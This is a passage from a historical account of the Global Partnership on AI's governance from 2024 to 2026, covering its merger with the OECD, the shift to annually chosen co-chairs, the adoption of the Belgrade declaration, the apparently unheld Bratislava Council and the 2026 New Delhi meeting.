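India had offered to host an extra ministers' meeting, and Jitin Prasada, an Indian minister of state, chaired it in New Delhi on 3 July. Hiroshi Yoshida spoke for Japan as outgoing chair and Jelena Begović for Serbia as incoming chair, according to *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. The bureau wrote that members reached a consensus "after extensive discussions". Most of those discussions must have taken place earlier, since the deadline for comments on the merger had passed five days before the meeting.

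In their declaration, the ministers announced the merger as an "integrated partnership" of all OECD and GPAI members, 44 countries in all. They agreed to admit new members and set work priorities by consensus. Earlier in the same declaration, they repeated their commitment to GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

The declaration has less to do with the chairs than the previous two did. Ministers did not thank the Lead Chair or the Support Chairs for their work. They credited the plan for GPAI's future to the working group, the Secretariat and the Executive Council. They welcomed Serbia's election but did not mention agriculture or shared computing, the two themes India had brought to the chair seven months earlier.

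India got more attention for its national programme at the public summit held around the meeting. The electronics ministry called the event the Global IndiaAI Summit and reported 2,000 people attending in person and more than 10,000 online. Six of the twelve sessions had IndiaAI in their titles and covered subjects such as Indian start-ups and language models for Indian languages. Health, agriculture and collaborative AI each had a session.

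India stayed on as a co-chair for the rest of 2024 under the transitional arrangements. It never became Outgoing Support Chair, the last of the three posts it had won in 2022, because the merger abolished that post before India was due to take it in 2025.

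## Serbia and the change to co-chairs, 2024 to 2026

Serbia, which was to follow India, also lost part of its term. On 7 March 2024, President Aleksandar Vučić announced that Serbia would help lead GPAI for three years, the second as Lead Chair, according to *Vucic* (2024), a report by the Serbian news agency Tanjug. Jelena Begović, the science minister, gave the same sequence in the Government of Serbia's *Serbia will chair GPAI for next three years*, with Serbia as incoming chair in the first year and outgoing chair in the third. Also on 7 March, GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger with the OECD. Serbia was Incoming Support Chair for a few months of 2024, co-chaired with Slovakia in 2025, and held no chair in 2026.

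The members seem to have elected Serbia late. They elected India in November 2022, just before it took the incoming seat, but ministers named no successor to India when they met in New Delhi in December 2023. Unless Serbia delayed announcing its election, the incoming seat was empty for about the first two months of 2024. Neither GPAI nor Serbia appears to have published a vote count or the names of other candidates.

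### One chair or two, chosen each year

GPAI's concept note of June 2024 sets out the rules that replaced the three seats. They create a Plenary of all members, which meets at least twice a year. At its last meeting of the year, the Plenary chooses the following year's chair or co-chairs by consensus. Any member country or the European Union can hold the post. The chair or co-chairs lead the Plenary, the Council of ministers and a Steering Group. The Steering Group meets about once a month to prepare the Plenary's decisions but cannot make any itself.

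Consensus is harder to reach than the simple majority required in the old election, because one determined member can block a candidate. Members therefore have to settle any rivalry before the Plenary decides, and sharing the post between two countries is an obvious way to do it. Each pair so far has combined a country outside the OECD with an OECD member: India with Slovakia, Serbia with Slovakia, and Singapore with South Korea. The rules do not require this, but it suits a partnership that promised both groups equal treatment, and it may be becoming a custom.

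India was GPAI's Lead Chair at the time of the merger, and Slovakia chaired the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, a committee of government officials, so the two were to lead the Plenary as its first co-chairs for the rest of 2024. For 2025, the concept note reserved one co-chair position for Serbia and left the Plenary to choose the other. The Plenary first met on 12–13 November 2024 and presumably chose Slovakia then, since a Slovak state secretary spoke as the other 2025 co-chair three weeks later.

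The concept note does not provide for an incoming or outgoing seat. Under the old rules, a future Lead Chair had about a year to prepare, but a country designated in November has a few weeks, and no other country has a duty to help it. Serbia was better placed because it had already spent some months in the incoming seat and its partner had been a co-chair since the summer. Singapore and South Korea had neither advantage in 2026, though South Korea had been among the countries due to sit on the first Steering Group.

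The incoming seat's main power, drafting the next year's themes, disappeared with the seat. The Steering Group now prepares the programme of work and the Plenary approves it. Co-chairs lead both bodies, so they can still push a subject they care about, but the OECD Secretariat seems to write the first draft. Its staff outlined the 2025 projects to ministers in Belgrade. In November 2025 they also presented the proposals for 2026, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

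The chair still had to pay for the ministers' meeting. A footnote to the concept note defines hosting the Council as bearing its cost, whether ministers meet in the chair's country or at OECD headquarters in Paris. GPAI's regular budget does not cover these meetings. The note does allow "other financial arrangements" and lets members change how often the Council meets, and both exceptions became relevant within two years.

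| Period | Co-chairs | Council meeting | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | India and Slovakia | Belgrade, 4 December 2024, chaired by Serbia | Belgrade declaration |
| 2025 | Serbia and Slovakia | Planned for Bratislava in November; probably not held | None known |
| 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | New Delhi, 20 February 2026, hosted by India | Co-chairs' summary statement |

### The Belgrade declaration

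Serbia chaired the Belgrade Council four weeks before its year as co-chair began. It did so under a transitional clause in the concept note, which continued the practice of hosting a summit before the calendar year of one's term. Titles were again used inconsistently. In a speech at the summit, the OECD thanked Serbia as "incoming co-Chair" and India and Slovakia as co-chairs, whereas the declaration describes Serbia and Slovakia as having the lead.

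The summit was held on 3 and 4 December at the Palace of Serbia. According to the Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), the organisers included the parliament, the science ministry and the United Nations Development Programme. Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024) reports more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts and describes the summit as Serbia's largest international event since 2021.

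GPAI's (2024) summary record of the ministers' meeting shows a chair's work in unusual detail. Begović presided for two and a half hours on 4 December. Members had already negotiated the declaration in drafting sessions, so her task was to get the nearly finished text approved without anyone reopening it.

Begović began with one member's request to delete the word "we" from the start of each sentence, to avoid repetition and to match earlier declarations. She told the meeting that the change was already in the draft because it did not affect the substance.

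Another suggestion was to mention UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of guidelines for governments. Begović reminded delegations how they had negotiated the draft and proposed keeping the negotiated text, since members did not all agree on including the reference. UNESCO had a representative at the meeting, and she tactfully stressed that working with the organization remained important to GPAI. The record does not show her arguing against the Recommendation itself. She did not need to, because GPAI decides by consensus and the lack of agreement was enough to keep the reference out. A late addition would probably also have led to requests for more, and governments that had already cleared the text at home might have had to clear it again.

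One delegation had a reservation about the references to gender. It stated in a written note that it understood the term as defined in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It could then accept the declaration without asking for changes.

The last difficulty was timing. Every delegation supported the text, but one needed longer to complete its internal approvals. That delegation is not named in the summary record, but it was almost certainly the European Union, because Begović told reporters the same day that the EU still had to finish an administrative procedure by the end of the year. The delegations agreed to her proposal that the declaration would count as adopted once all of them had completed their procedures, and that the Secretariat would then notify members and publish it.

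EU governments opened a written vote on 18 December and all approved the text by the next day, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). The delay was fairly routine: EU governments had also approved the New Delhi declaration more than three weeks after ministers met there, according to a Council notice of 26 July with the same title.

On 26 December Serbia's science ministry announced the official adoption of the Belgrade declaration (Tanjug, 2024). It is uncertain which day the Secretariat posted the text. Under the procedure agreed in Belgrade, the Secretariat should not have posted it before 19 December, and the Serbian announcement suggests that it was public by about the 26th. The declaration still bears the date of the meeting, 4 December.

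Begović slightly overstated the attendance when she said that all 45 countries attending had agreed to the declaration. The record lists heads of delegation from 36 countries and the EU, five of them online, while 45 is the whole membership, including the EU. The ministry later counted all 44 member states and the EU as having agreed, according to the Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, so the eight absent countries must have given their consent some other way.

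Little in the declaration is recognisably Serbian. Ministers did not endorse an aim of Serbia's own, as they had for Japan and India. According to the text published by GPAI, they supported only its "continued effort to drive consensus on its new model". Ministers gave more room to India's subjects. They put sustainable agriculture on a long list of topics for future work, along with ways to narrow the gaps between countries in AI infrastructure, data and resources. They also acknowledged India's efforts to bring members and experts together.

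Serbia may have contributed a clause on the "critical role" of the sciences. Begović ran a science ministry and told reporters after the meeting that Serbia was on the right track in getting science more involved. But no drafts are public, and most governments could have proposed such a clause themselves and would have accepted it from others.

Five months after the merger, ministers also confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

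### The Bratislava plan

GPAI's ministers met again on 9 February 2025 in Paris, the day before the AI Action Summit there. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia, according to *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, an article in the Romanian business publication Outsourcing Today. France also invited ministers from 20 other states. The meeting probably did not count as a session of the Council. Begović had closed the Belgrade meeting by announcing that the next Council would take place in Bratislava at the end of 2025, and the OECD's list of the Council's texts, *GPAI Declarations*, includes nothing from Paris.

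Slovakia seemed keen to host. Ivan Ivančin, a state secretary at the ministry responsible for digital affairs, said in Belgrade that his country wanted to keep playing a leading role in the global management of AI, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*.

By May 2025, Slovakia had set out its plan for the summit in the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), a note for EU ministers. Slovakia wrote that it would host the summit on 25 and 26 November and that GPAI and the OECD had completed their procedures for it. Serbia and Slovakia would form a "Ministerial Bureau" to advise on its organisation and substance. The first day would cover computing power, energy, cooling and data. On the second, participants would discuss investment, safety, farming and jobs, and hear about SAFE, the experts' project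 on generative AI. Ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" with directions for GPAI's work in 2026.

The Council almost certainly did not meet there. GPAI's Plenary met in Paris on 12–14 November, where members reviewed the year's projects and discussed the 2026 work plan. Bratislava hosted a large AI event on 24–26 November, close to the planned summit's dates, but it was about education. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes this Bratislava AI Forum as three events: a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. Slovakia's education ministry organised it with the OECD, according to Radio Slovakia International's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). A different ministry, Ivančin's, had represented Slovakia in GPAI.

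The high-level summit could in theory have included a session of GPAI's ministers. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, was in Bratislava, and TASR's *Drucker* (2025), a report by Slovakia's news agency, mentions ministers and ministry representatives from nearly 40 countries. But Cedefop's account of the forum does not mention GPAI, and the OECD's list of declarations ends with Belgrade. The best evidence against such a session is that the co-chairs wrote the following February that the Belgrade declaration had guided GPAI's work. If ministers had adopted a newer declaration in Bratislava to guide the work of 2026, the co-chairs would surely have cited it.

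Neither GPAI nor Slovakia appears to have announced or explained a cancellation. Possible reasons, though these are guesses, are the cost to the host, the overlap with the education forum, and India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which gave ministers another occasion to meet only three months later. As a result, Serbia, which had expected a full year as Lead Chair, chaired no known Council meeting during 2025, and Slovakia gave up the co-chair after about a year and a half without hosting one.

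### Singapore and South Korea

South Korea and Singapore became co-chairs in 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India*, 2026). Under the concept note, the Plenary should have designated them at its last meeting of 2025, which was probably the November meeting in Paris. NICT did not mention a decision on the chairs in its report of that meeting.

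The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than fourteen months after the Belgrade meeting. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's science minister, co-chaired the meeting. India's electronics ministry hosted the two-and-a-half-hour session, which was closed to the public, alongside the AI Impact Summit, according to *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a page by the OECD's AI observatory.

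Under the concept note, the chairs are expected to host and pay, but India, which held no chair, hosted for the third time in just over two years. If India hosted in the note's sense of the word, it also paid. The arrangement saved the co-chairs the expense of a summit and gave GPAI's ministers a reason to travel, but it made their meeting a side event at a conference that was not GPAI's own.

The outcome was also more modest than in Belgrade. The co-chairs issued a summary of the discussion, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), instead of a declaration by all the ministers. The OECD's observatory dates the *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) to 24 February, four days after the meeting, whereas approval of the Belgrade text took about three weeks. A summary in the co-chairs' own name presumably did not need formal consent from every government. It also commits members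 to less than GPAI's declarations, which are themselves non-binding, because it records only what the co-chairs understood ministers to have said.

Teo and Bae reported that ministers had welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, which brought GPAI to 46 countries and the EU. They listed the projects that ministers had singled out as priorities:

- tracking of public policy on AI, and live data on computing capacity and investment
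- wider use of the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process
- analysis of AI agents
- more tools in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
- the effect of AI on agriculture and other sectors

Much of this predates the two co-chairs. In its Belgrade speech, the OECD had described a toolkit for governments, a database of computing resources and a way to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct. The work on agriculture goes back to India's 2023 programme. Work on the agents project began in 2025, when NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) mentioned preparations by the Tokyo centre and the Secretariat. The programme continued through a change of both co-chairs without any support seats, largely because the same Secretariat and expert centres did the work.

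According to IANS, Bae called for "tangible outcomes" from AI and said South Korea wanted to share its progress in infrastructure and talent with other countries. The joint statement has no separate passage on what South Korea or Singapore hoped to do with the chair.

The Plenary met again in Paris on 9–11 June 2026. According to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026), members heard progress reports on the 2025–2026 work plan, and Yuko Harayama, head of the Tokyo centre, presented case studies on AI agents from interviews with companies and other organisations. NICT called this the fifth Plenary and the June 2025 meeting the second, so the Plenary must have met twice in between, once in November and once on another occasion. Members could have settled the 2026 co-chairs at either meeting.

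In mid-2026, *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI's description of itself on the OECD's website, still showed no Council meeting after the one in February. As of early December, GPAI does not appear to have announced a later meeting or named its co-chairs for 2027. Under the concept note, the Plenary should choose them at its last meeting of 2026, so they may have only weeks to prepare.
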